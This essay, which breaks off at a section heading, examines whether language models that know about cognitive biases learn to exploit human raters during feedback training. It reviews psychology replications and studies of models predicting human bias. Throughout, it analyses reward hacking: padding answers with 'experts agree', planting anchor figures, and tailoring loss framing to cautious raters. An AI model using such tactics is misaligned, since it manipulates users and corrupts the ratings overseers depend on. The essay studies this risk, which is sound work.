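# Whether knowing about cognitive biases leads language models to exploit them

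## Cognitive biases, feedback training, and the difference between knowing and using

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of good reasoning. Psychologists have catalogued dozens of them, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned from much of what psychologists wrote. They can usually give a decent definition of anchoring, for example. Developers also train these models on ratings, many of which come from people, who have these biases themselves. A model could therefore learn to earn good ratings by exploiting its raters' biases. It is less clear whether its knowledge of psychology would help it do so.

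Suppose a model can correctly define the authority effect as people's tendency to accept a claim more readily when it comes with the name of an expert or an institution. A user then asks the same model whether to rinse rice before cooking it. Two sentences about surface starch would answer the question, but the model might also begin with "experts agree that". The model has consulted no experts, and the phrase tells the user nothing more about rice. If the people who rate answers tend to score this version a little higher, the phrase is an exploit, meaning a feature of a response that raises its score without making it better. The model can explain why the phrase works, but that doesn't show that its knowledge of the authority effect played any part in producing the phrase.

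### Three biases, and how well they replicate

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they saw beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

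Anchoring in general replicates very well, though the evidence for the wheel is weaker. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, reran thirteen psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Their anchoring questions concerned four quantities, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and the effect was significant in every sample for every question. It ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 in Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. Psychologists commonly call 0.8 large. But the experimenters chose those anchors themselves instead of drawing them at random. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average at 0.825 on a nearly identical scale. It also reports weaker or null effects when the number is random, as it was meant to be with the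 wheel, and when people have incentives, which Tversky and Kahneman had found to make no difference. The random case probably matters little for a rater reading a chatbot's answer, since any number in an answer looks like information.

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to pick one of two programs against it. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain option. A separate group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths (400 people will die, against a one-in-three chance that nobody will), and only 22% chose it. University faculty and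 physicians showed the same reversal.

Klein and colleagues replicated this effect at about half its original size (0.60 against 1.13). There is also some disagreement about its cause. In the original wording, the certain option mentions only the 200 survivors and leaves the reader to work out the other 400, while the risky option states both possible outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, traced part of the effect to such mismatches. DeKay's 2026 follow-up, with 1,697 people, found that framing effects persist when the descriptions match and are complete.

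The authority effect is the tendency to accept a claim more readily when it is attributed to an expert or an institution. *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (2022) describes a study that showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements under the name of either a scientist or a spiritual guru. Across all 24 countries, people found the statements more credible when they came from the scientist.

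The closest thing to a replication in the project by Klein and colleagues tested whether people agree more with a quotation when it is attributed to someone they like. With George Washington and Osama bin Laden as the supposed speakers, the effect size was 0.32. The effect was significant in only 47% of the samples and was stronger in American ones. That experiment tests liking at least as much as authority. Both studies also compare one named source with another, so neither measures the effect of adding "experts agree" to a sentence with no source, as in the rice example.

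Nobody in these experiments was rating a chatbot. Paid labeling work is closer to that task, and *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) cites earlier research in which cognitive biases significantly degraded crowdworkers' labels. It seems safe to assume that raters have biases of this sort, but the size of any particular bias is much less certain.

### Feedback training

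Feedback training makes highly rated responses more likely. Before it begins, a model has already learned to continue text by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of documents, and usually to follow instructions by imitating examples. One can treat the model at this point as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and call it the starting policy. For the rice question, it might give the plain answer 97 times in 100 and the version with "experts agree" 3 times.

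Training then runs in a loop. Software draws several responses to the same request from the policy, and each response gets a score. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The loop then repeats with the slightly altered policy.

People are too slow and expensive to score every response in that loop, so developers commonly ask raters to compare a limited number of response pairs and train a second model, called the reward model, on their choices. The reward model predicts how raters would score responses they have never seen. Developers may also use a judge, a language model that scores responses in place of a person, usually under written instructions.

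Feedback training can turn a slight human bias into a fixed rule. Suppose that raters choosing between two equally good answers pick the one that mentions experts 53 times out of 100. The bias would be hard to notice in any single rater, and most would probably deny that the mention swayed them. But a reward model trained on thousands of these choices may learn to give every answer that mentions experts a slightly higher score, whatever the topic, and further training would keep pushing the language model to add such mentions. The result would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score through exploits instead of doing the task as intended.

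The algorithm receives responses and their scores but not the reasons for the scores, and it needs no theory of the rater. It can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so if the starting policy practically never produces "experts agree", there is nothing to reinforce. How quickly the phrase becomes common depends on how often it appears at first and how much it raises the score. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, which makes the starting point matter more. But each update changes parameters that the model also uses for many other responses, so rewarding one phrase on one topic can shift behavior that nobody scored.

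### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A person can recite the rules of chess and play terribly, or play well without being able to write the rules down. Ryle rejected the idea that skilled action always consists of considering a rule and then applying it. He argued that people can consider a rule well or badly, so considering it well would require first considering another rule, and so on without end.

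Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed his conclusion in 2001. They argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle is a kind of knowing that something is the case. In their view, the rider knows that a particular way of riding is a way to ride a bicycle, and grasps this fact in a practical manner. But even on this account, passing a written exam about bicycles is not enough to show that someone knows how to ride one.

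A language model's closest equivalent to knowing-that is its declarative knowledge, which is what it can state or answer questions about, such as the definition of anchoring. Its closest equivalent to knowing-how is the ability to write a passage that influences a reader. People often learn the definition from a lecture and the skill from practice, but a language model learns both from text. Its training documents include psychology textbooks that define the authority effect, as well as a large amount of advertising, press releases and opinion columns that use it, mostly by writers who never studied it. A model could therefore pick up "experts agree" as a writing habit unconnected to the definition.

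A policy can also be able to do something without being inclined to do it. Its propensity for a behavior is how often it produces that behavior when no one has asked for it.

Between a textbook definition and a general habit of exploiting raters there are, then, several things that a model might or might not do. Researchers can test each of them separately. In order of distance from the textbook:

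1. Describe the bias. The model defines the authority effect, or names it when it sees an example. Success here may be little more than recall. The wheel-of-fortune experiment is so famous that Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, who tested six small models for anchoring of their own, left it out of the rankings in case the models had met it in training.
2. Predict its effect on a person. Given both versions of the rice answer, the model says which one a rater will prefer, and ideally by how much. Definitions don't help with the second part. Nothing in them reveals that anchoring came out several times stronger than the effect of a liked name when Klein and colleagues measured both.
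3. Produce it on request. Someone asks for an answer that leans on authority, and the model writes one that works on readers.
4. Produce it unasked. The phrase turns up in an ordinary answer to an ordinary question, at some measurable rate.
5. Be rewarded for it. Raters, a reward model or a judge score the answer higher because of the phrase, and training makes the phrase more common.
6. Extend it to other biases. After reward for appeals to authority alone, the model also starts to plant convenient numbers, or to describe options in terms of losses where that wins approval.

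A model need not know about a bias before it learns to use it. Training could reward a model for writing "experts agree" even if it answered every question about the authority effect incorrectly. Another model could answer them all correctly and never use the phrase.

### Two positions on the link

On one view, a model that already knows about biases needs little further training to exploit them. Training can reinforce only responses that the model produces, but a model that can already describe a bias, predict its effect and produce it on request will combine these abilities in some responses if it is sampled enough. This is most plausible for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could write that a person will rate the answer and that people trust experts, and then include an appeal to expert opinion, all at the first attempt. If the response scores highly,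 training reinforces the reasoning as well as the appeal. The same reasoning applies equally well to anchoring and framing, so the model could begin to exploit biases that no rater had yet rewarded it for exploiting.

The opposing view is that a model has to learn to use a bias separately from learning about it, and that the knowledge matters little. A model that knew nothing about psychology would still sometimes write "experts agree", because the phrase appears in ordinary prose. Raters would still slightly prefer answers that included it, and feedback training would still make it common. A model that knew every fact about psychology might never use them when answering a question about rice, and training would then have nothing to amplify. On this view, a learned exploit should stay narrow. The model would write "experts agree" more often, and perhaps "studies show", but would not change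 how it handles numbers.

Finding a model that both knows a bias and exploits it does little to show whether the knowledge caused the exploitation. A better test would take two models that initially use the phrase equally often, give only one of them the knowledge, and put both through the same training. If knowledge helps, the informed model should learn the exploit faster and use it more, but if knowledge matters little, the two should behave about the same. Most of the direct experiments use coding loopholes or biased automatic judges in place of human biases because these are easier to control, so applying their results to human raters requires further argument.

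Neither view has to be right about every exploit. Random variation will quickly produce a simple verbal habit like saying "experts agree", and knowledge of biases may well play no part in that. But it would hardly ever lead a model to build a whole answer around losses to suit a particular rater who seems cautious. A model might need to know what framing is to do that.

If knowing about cognitive biases makes a model much more likely to exploit them, then keeping material on persuasion and bias out of the training data might make exploitation less likely, though the model would explain psychology badly. If that knowledge has little effect, filtering the data would be mostly wasted effort, and developers would do better to fix the ratings used in feedback training.

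## People who know about biases and algorithms that do not

People sometimes know about a bias and fail to exploit it, and an algorithm can exploit one that nobody has described to it. The evidence for both comes from experiments without language models. These experiments involve the biases of real people, which most experiments on language models do not, but the tasks are very simple. In a typical task, a person clicks on one of two squares.

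### Setting a default

A default is the option people get unless they choose another, and the default effect is their tendency to stay with it. Some countries, for example, treat everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, and have much higher consent rates than countries where people must opt in. *Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis in which the average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.68, a little below the average for anchoring.

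*Default neglect in attempts at social influence* (Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people can use this effect on others. One participant, the "choice architect", had to get another to pick a particular one of two options, and could use the effect by presenting that option as the default. Across 11 studies and more than 2,800 participants, including managers, medical students and ordinary American adults, architects did so about half the time, as often as if they had chosen at random. Experience and feedback did not seem to help. In a survey of members of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, 90.1% had expected people to use defaults successfully.

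It is less clear that these architects knew about the default effect. In *The Power of Doing Nothing* (2018), an article from Stanford GSB, the business school where most of the team worked, the researchers explain that participants who were asked about laziness correctly predicted that lazy people stick with defaults, while those asked simply about defaults failed to predict that people would stick with them. The participants knew something relevant but did not use it to predict the effect, let alone to choose a tactic. Default neglect is therefore a weaker example of people knowing about a bias without using it than it first appears.

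Jung, Sun and Nelson replied in 2018 that people can recognize, learn and apply default effects, and that the original result came from the study's materials. They moved the game to three new contexts and found that architects chose the better default 65.3% of the time. Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Jung et al*, objected that the new versions measured beliefs about defaults rather than the act of setting one. If they are right, the exchange strengthens the case for a gap, since people would hold the correct belief about two-thirds of the time but act on it only half the time. But the objection fits badly with their own finding that people did not predict the effect when asked.

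In *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2020) re-examined the original materials and found a flaw. In one of the 2017 studies, the architect plays a chief executive who wants a new employee to choose, for example, the job with higher pay ($630 a week and 10 vacation days) over the job with more vacation ($600 and 20 days). The architect picks one of two texts to give the employee. The text that makes the high-paying job the default describes the choice as a possible switch, so it lists the advantage and the drawback of the other job. An architect who wants to promote high pay therefore has to pick the text that describes the extra vacation, and many people would reasonably avoid that text.

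McKenzie and colleagues replicated the original result when they used the original texts. Only 38.6% of 259 students chose the better default, significantly fewer than chance. Another 265 students from the same pool got a simplified version, in which they assigned the employee to one job and let the employee ask for the other. Of these students, 61.5% chose correctly. In a further experiment, the team kept the complicated task but rewrote the texts to describe the advantage and drawback of staying in the current job. The share of correct choices rose from 44.2% to 57.2%.

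People did even better on even simpler tasks. In one, 146 students were asked to text a friend about lunch, and 87.7% proposed the restaurant that the experimenters had told them to prefer, leaving it to the friend to object. In another, 167 students set the default order of two university courses. Of these, 77.8% chose correctly, and most of the others gave explanations suggesting that they had ignored the preference assigned to them.

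Some of the 87.7% in the lunch result, though, may be cases of people using the default effect without knowing about it. A person who wants to eat at restaurant X will naturally write "I'll meet you at X" without thinking about defaults. McKenzie and colleagues themselves argue that a default often works as an implicit recommendation, and people can recommend what they want without knowing any psychology.

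The evidence supports only a narrow version of default neglect, in which people who could set a useful default when nothing else is at issue often fail to do so when the task draws their attention to something else, such as the wording of a sales pitch. Even in the simplified job task, more than a third of students chose the wrong default.

Using a default may also be pointless at times. McKenzie and colleagues describe a repeated game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which architects set the best default 98% of the time when their interests matched the other player's, and 56% of the time when their interests conflicted. A player who has reason to distrust the default can ignore it, so architects who rarely use defaults aren't necessarily ignorant of their effect.

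### An adversary with no psychology

The opposite case is an algorithm that steers people successfully without explicit knowledge of any bias. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built one in two stages.

They first fitted a small neural network, the learner model, to records of people doing a task while nobody tried to steer them. The network predicts a person's next action from their earlier actions and rewards and what is currently on the screen. Its memory has only three to ten units.

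They then froze the learner model and trained a second network, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning. At each step, the adversary chose what the simulated person would see or win, and it received a reward when the simulated person behaved as the researchers intended. They used a simulation because training on real people would have taken far too long. After training, they used the adversary on real people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

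In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and after each choice they saw a smiley or a sad face showing whether they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It was designed to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not make the target more generous. The researchers fitted the learner model to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

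The adversary relied mostly on the timing of rewards. A reward on a square the player doesn't click goes unseen but still counts towards the 25. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target repeatedly until the simulated player settled on it. It then rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards without changing the player's habits much, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to click there. With a player who tended to alternate after an unrewarded click, it placed the other square's reward just after the player had tried that square and gone back to the target.

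A second task tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of them. The adversary could change only the timing of the rare shapes, and it received no information about how each person was doing. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the original data had made more mistakes. The 139 people who faced this arrangement made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order. This is a small effect, although the adversary had little control over the task.

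The last task was an investment game of ten rounds. In each round a person received 20 units and could give any number of them to the adversary. The researchers tripled the amount, and the adversary returned between none and all of it. They trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a version that repaid at random. Another version, trained by the same method but rewarded for equalizing the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them.

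The adversary did not need a theory of human weakness to do this. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that it exploits "distilled, implicit generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases", but they leave the relationship between its tactics and the biases in textbooks to future research. The adversary did have some information about people. In the choice and investment tasks, it received the learner model's prediction of the person's next action at every step, so it could use good predictions of human behavior without having any description of that behavior.

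Those predictions were also specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary for the choice task against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards and tends to pick the better one. This adversary got the Q-learner to choose the target 73.4% of the time. What each adversary had learned was largely useless against the other's opponent, even though the task was the same. The adversary trained for humans got the Q-learner to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the Q-learning adversary got the model of human players to choose it only 58.1% of the time.

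### Intuition against computed designs

The task with the two squares comes from a contest that allows a fairly direct comparison between psychological insight and calculation. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited academics to design reward schedules that would push people towards one of two options. Entrants could use qualitative psychological principles or quantitative models of choice, and the organizers wanted to know which would work better. Each player made 100 choices for a cent per reward, with 25 rewards for each option. Entries to the static track fixed every reward in advance, while those to the dynamic track could react to what the player did.

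Accounts of who won differ. According to a Technion UK release (2025) on the results that Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein published, first place went to a schedule based on CATIE, a computational model of choice. But in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) analyzed the data from all 3,521 players and found that their own two entries to the dynamic track, which they had designed by intuition, beat everything else. Both accounts can be true if the release covers only the static track, as the organizers' earlier preprint did.

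The dynamic entries were based on the intuition that people like regularity and will stay with an option to follow a pattern. At first, every second click on the target earned a reward, then every third, fourth and fifth, and towards the end the intervals shortened again. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped and resumed only after the player had returned to the target for a while. The algorithm placed the other option's rewards where a player who stuck with the target would miss them, and left any remaining rewards for the final choices.

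Players chose the target 70.4% of the time with one version and 69.2% with the other. Both versions beat the static schedule that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues used as their benchmark by about five percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals of 3 to 8 and 2 to 7. That puts the static schedule at roughly 65%, so most of the shift away from 50% was possible without reacting to the player. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly between the two options did better, collecting 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

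The winning algorithm could respond to each click and the static schedule could not, so the margin reflects both the intuitive idea behind the algorithm and its ability to react. It therefore doesn't show that intuition beats calculation. The adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues is a better comparison, since it played the same game and also reacted to each player. It reached 70%, and the two versions of the intuitive design averaged 69.8%. The adversary and the intuitive design were tested on different groups of players, and nobody compared them directly, but there is no sign of a large difference.

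The psychologists also reasoned their way to many of the tactics that the adversary found by trial and error. Both rewarded the target option early and then less often, and both hid the other option's rewards from players who had stopped choosing it.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of 1.16 in Cohen's d for their algorithm. They contrast it with a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. The meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Effects as large as the algorithm's may occur only in games where the designer controls every reward.

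### What carries over to language models

Developers who train a language model against a reward model go through much the same two stages. The experiments with the adversary therefore give good reason to believe that feedback training can produce an exploit in a model with no knowledge of psychology. They also suggest that part of the exploit may work only on the model of the person. The adversary got 76.4% from its simulated players and 70% from real ones. Dezfouli and colleagues tentatively attribute the gap to differences between the people who supplied the data and those who took the test.

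The comparison is much weaker for how the adversary found its tactics. It had four possible moves in the choice task (pay on both squares, on neither, or on just one), two in the self-control task and five in the investment game. In a session of 100 choices, an adversary moving at random would make each of the four moves about 25 times, so it would be sure to try any useful one. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of words and word fragments at every step. Random choices would practically never produce even a short phrase like "experts agree that", so the phrase has to come from the starting policy.

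The adversary also had far more practice than any person in the default studies. For the choice task, the researchers compared versions trained for 100,000 to 900,000 iterations, all against simulated players. The adversary usually learned the result of each move immediately, because it was rewarded whenever the simulated player chose the target. A language model may get one score for an entire answer, which makes it hard to tell which phrase earned the score. The adversary that equalized earnings was rewarded only at the end of the game, but it had just five moves in each of ten rounds. That allows fewer than ten million possible sequences, vastly fewer than the number of possible paragraphs of ordinary length.

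Because of these differences, knowledge could matter more for language models than it did for the adversary. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues started from an idea about people, made several design decisions that they admit were arbitrary, and still matched a system that had practiced against simulated players hundreds of thousands of times. Their knowledge seems to have replaced a lot of trial and error. A language model has both the psychology literature and the kind of feedback the adversary had, so the literature might reduce the trial and error it needs, if the model draws on it while answering.

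The default studies give some reason to doubt that it would, but feedback training can reinforce an exploit that succeeds only occasionally. Even with the confusing materials, 38.6% of students set the better default. A starting policy that used an exploit that often would give training plenty to reinforce, so neglect would protect raters only if the policy almost never used the exploit.

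## What language models can say and predict about human biases

A language model trained on the psychology literature may still be unable to predict how a bias will affect the person reading its answer. Researchers can ask a model to define a bias such as anchoring, to recognize it in a new case, or to predict how much it will affect a particular person's judgment. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

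### Defining, recognizing and predicting

A model can answer a definition question, such as "What is anchoring?", from memory. Studies of prediction generally assume that models have this knowledge and do not score it.

A recognition item might describe a buyer who views a house with an asking price of $900,000, then sees a similar one for $700,000 and calls it a bargain, and ask the model to name the bias that may be at work. *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Atreides and Kelley that language models could reliably detect 188 biases in text, and did so better than people. But their examples include circular reasoning, which a careful reader can find in the text itself. A description of one buyer can't establish anchoring, because the buyer might have thought $700,000 a bargain anyway. Only a comparison with buyers who never saw the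 first house would show whether seeing it made a difference.

In a prediction item, a model estimates how much a bias changes a person's behavior. For example, Anna, a 43-year-old nurse, sees a $900,000 house before making an offer on a second house. The model predicts her offer, then predicts what she would have offered if the first house had cost $500,000. The difference between the two answers is the predicted size of the bias, which researchers can check against what real people do. Models do much worse on these items.

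### Predicting rational gamblers

The best-known evidence is now two model generations old. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used records of people choosing between two gambles, such as a sure $5 or a 60% chance of $10. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict what a person would choose in up to 9,831 of these problems. Their benchmark for rational choice is always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability ($6 against $5 in this example).

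People's real choices correlated with this benchmark at 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o's predictions of those choices correlated with it at 0.94 when the model reasoned step by step. Liu and colleagues did not ask the models about irrationality. Models of that generation could discuss it readily, but the ones tested predicted little of it in the people in the problems.

The predictions were so rational because GPT-4o reasoned before answering. When it had to answer at once, its predictions were mostly noisy, and their correlation with the benchmark was only 0.28. Reasoning also raised their correlation with people's actual choices from 0.48 to 0.61, since people do lean towards the better gamble, but GPT-4o overestimated how strongly they do. When asked to make the same predictions for monkeys, it gave answers that were less rational and closer to the human data. It seems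 that GPT-4o could represent an irrational chooser but did not represent people that way.

Psychologists have found that people make a similar mistake about each other, treating others as nearly perfectly rational when they infer preferences from choices. On one such task, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. A model that learns from human writing may therefore learn people's beliefs about how others behave, which are not quite accurate.

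### Framing and the status quo in conversation

The more recent *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested specific biases by having 1,648 people talk to a chatbot that eventually gave them a choice problem. Three of the six problems concerned framing: a version of the disease problem, a choice of restaurant with the distance given in miles or in minutes, and a choice, with or without a mention of sustainability, between public transit and a car. The other three concerned status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the current option, which is closely related to the default effect. In one of these, some participants read that they already taught at College A and had an offer from College B, some read the reverse, and some read a neutral version.

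Pilli and Nallur measured each effect as the difference between groups in the share of people choosing an option, so a single answer can't show a bias in this design. They express the difference in Cohen's h, which runs from 0 to about 3.14. The maximum occurs when everyone in one group and nobody in the other picks the option. A shift from 50% to 72% gives an h of about 0.46.

They also varied the conversation before the choice. Some participants answered easy yes-or-no questions, for instance about music, while others had to compare several artists' fees and ratings and remember the details. The harder conversation significantly increased the framing effect in the disease and travel problems but made no significant difference in the rest.

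The researchers then gave seven models each participant's demographic details and the transcript up to the choice, and had the models answer in that person's place. They scored individual predictions by how often the model's choice matched the person's. For population-level predictions, they pooled each model's answers and calculated the bias as they had for people. They also varied the instruction. In the minimal version, they told the model only that it was a participant in a research study. In another, they asked it to answer naturally as a human, and in the strongest, they told it to be highly susceptible to biases such as framing, status quo bias and anchoring.

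The table gives the size of each bias in Cohen's h, first after the easy conversation and then after the hard one.

| Choice problem | People | GPT-4.1, minimal instruction | GPT-4.1, instruction to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease (framing) | 0.21 / 0.73 | 1.77 / 2.45 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| Restaurant (framing) | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.24 | 1.17 / 0.93 |
| Travel (framing) | 0.23 / 0.57 | 2.22 / 1.98 | 0.35 / 0.74 |
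| Budget (status quo) | 0.78 / 0.79 | 1.50 / 0.89 | 2.78 / 2.78 |
| Investment (status quo) | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.01 | 2.77 / 2.76 |
| College job (status quo) | 0.46 / 0.58 | 2.78 / 2.77 | 2.19 / 2.63 |

With the minimal instruction, GPT-4.1 exaggerated the bias in 11 of the 12 cases. In the college problem, almost all of its simulated participants stayed where they were, a very different prediction from one that assumes people are rational. The instruction to be biased brought GPT-4.1 closer to people on the disease and travel problems, but it also produced a very large status quo effect in the investment problem, where people showed almost none. That instruction named status quo bias without explaining it, so GPT-4.1 could evidently apply the term without a definition, but it did not correctly predict when the bias occurs or how strong it is.

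Pilli and Nallur report how often each model in the full set agreed with the human data on whether there was a significant bias. With the minimal instruction, GPT-4.1-mini agreed in 10 of 12 cases, GPT-4.1 in 9, GPT-5-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b in 8, Qwen3 in 7, Llama 4 in 5 and GPT-5 in 4. People showed a significant bias in six cases, so a model that never showed one would have agreed in 6. GPT-5 must therefore have shown at least two biases that people did not, and excessive rationality can't fully explain its result. The measure is crude, because some of the human effects that missed significance may be real but small.

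Pilli and Nallur write in their abstract that the models' predictions reproduced "the same bias patterns" as people. That is fair to say of the GPT-4.1 models if it means only that a bias was present, but even GPT-4.1 got the size of the bias badly wrong.

With the full transcript, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 76% of individual people's choices in the investment problem and 72% in the budget problem, but only 53% in the college problem and 48% in the restaurant problem, where guessing would give about 50%. Replacing the participants' own replies with random text made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 seems to have based its predictions mostly on the kind of conversation and very little on the person in it.

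Asking a model to answer as a person also mixes its predictions about people with its own biases. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, found biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of answers when 45 models made their own choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, argue that such biases come from a different mechanism in models than in people. A model could therefore reproduce a human bias without predicting it in people. However, Liu and colleagues got similar results whether they asked for a prediction or for role-play, so role-play still provides some evidence of what models predict about people.

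### Do newer models still expect rational people?

Much of the recent evidence comes from digital twins, language models that are given a real person's answers to a long survey and then answer new questions as that person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 people and repeats several classic experiments on them. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54, regardless of the anchor they had seen. The twins failed to set aside a fact that most of their human counterparts would not have known. They did show anchoring when estimating the height of the tallest redwood.

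Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran six models on the same data. Of 16 bias experiments, Gemma 4 reproduced the human result in 5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 11, with the other four models in between. In a task where the best strategy is to always bet on the more likely outcome, every model did so, compared with 30% of people. Anchoring almost disappeared in the models' responses. None of the three DeepSeek models, including V4-Flash, showed the framing effect. The lowest and highest scorers, Gemma 4 and V4-Flash, are the newest of the six, so newer models are not reliably better or worse at reproducing human results.

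Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins on 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They list "hyper-rationality" among the twins' main distortions. The twins did not reproduce two well-known effects in which adding a third option changes how people choose between the other two. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one. The researchers suspect that the classic experiment was in the models' training data.

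If so, models may reproduce a bias when they recognize the experiment and otherwise give the sensible answer. That would also help explain why GPT-4.1 exaggerated status quo bias. It may have applied the textbook finding that people stay put to every simulated professor. But the DeepSeek models missed the framing effect, which is one of the most famous in psychology, so recognition cannot fully explain the results. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that as models scale up, their own answers become more human-like on questions of preference and often more rational on questions of belief. This fits the disappearance of anchoring but not the missing framing effect.

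Models from 2025 and 2026 therefore still overestimate how rational people are, mainly when a question has a correct answer or the experiment is unfamiliar. They can also predict far too much bias, so the rationality assumption no longer describes their errors in general.

Language models still predict individual people's answers poorly. Across the 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin's answers and those of its human counterpart was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographic information. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for most of this work, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro beat their best result with it. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the outcomes, which makes it hard to use the twins to identify who is easily swayed.

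Training on more data about human choices may not fix this. Centaur is a version of Llama trained further on people's behavior in psychology experiments, and Peng and colleagues got worse twins from it than from GPT. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports that Centaur performed near chance on a task that people did well, and no better than comparable Llama models.

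### How much a wrong prediction protects raters

None of these studies asked people to rate a chatbot's answers, so any conclusion about exploitation is an inference. Suppose a user asks what to pay for a logo. A model could simply recommend $800, or it could first mention that some agencies charge $5,000 to make $800 look modest. If the model predicts that the rater will ignore the irrelevant number, it has no reason to include it, even if it can explain anchoring in detail. It may even predict a lower rating because of the clutter.

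Overestimating a bias is much less of an obstacle to exploiting it than predicting no bias. A model choosing between two answers only has to predict which one will score higher, so it makes the same choice whether it predicts an effect of 0.46 or 2.78, unless the exploit also makes the answer noticeably worse. However, a model that predicted status quo bias as often as GPT-4.1 did under the strongest instruction would waste effort trying to exploit it on investment questions, where people did not show it.

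The obvious objection is that feedback training does not consult the model's predictions. Let p be the probability that the model includes the $5,000 figure, and let δ be the average amount by which the figure raises the score. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with only these two versions of the answer, training increases the log-odds of including the figure at a rate proportional to

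p(1 − p)δ.

This expression has no term for the model's predictions about its raters. If p is 3% and δ is positive, the figure becomes more common, even if the model would confidently predict that raters ignore such things.

The objection is correct, so a model's mistaken belief that raters are rational cannot protect them from an exploit the model already produces fairly often. The belief can still matter by lowering p. A model that reasons before it answers might decide that the figure is pointless and include it 3 times in 10,000 instead of 3 times in 100. Training would then reinforce the figure about a hundred times more weakly at first, and a typical batch of sampled answers would not contain it.

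Prediction would matter more for exploits whose effect depends on the rater. Suppose that describing options in terms of losses raises cautious raters' scores by a tenth of a point and lowers everyone else's by the same amount, and that half of all raters are cautious. δ then averages zero, so training would not tend to make that wording more common overall. The model could gain only by using it with cautious raters, whom it would have to recognize from some sign in the conversation. Reward could eventually teach the model to link that sign to the wording, but only if the two occurred together often enough. A model that could tell who was cautious, and what that person would prefer, would need far less trial and error. The weak results for individual twins, and GPT-4.1's insensitivity to what participants had written, suggest that models are still poor at this.

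## Models that do not act on what they know

A language model that can explain anchoring may still shift its own estimates toward an irrelevant number. If knowledge of a bias governed the model's behavior, the model should be able to spot such a number and disregard it. Models' own biases can therefore be used to test whether models act on what they know, but the test is imperfect because resisting a bias is a different task from exploiting it in someone else. The experiments below measure models' own decisions, without human raters.

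### How researchers measure a model's biases

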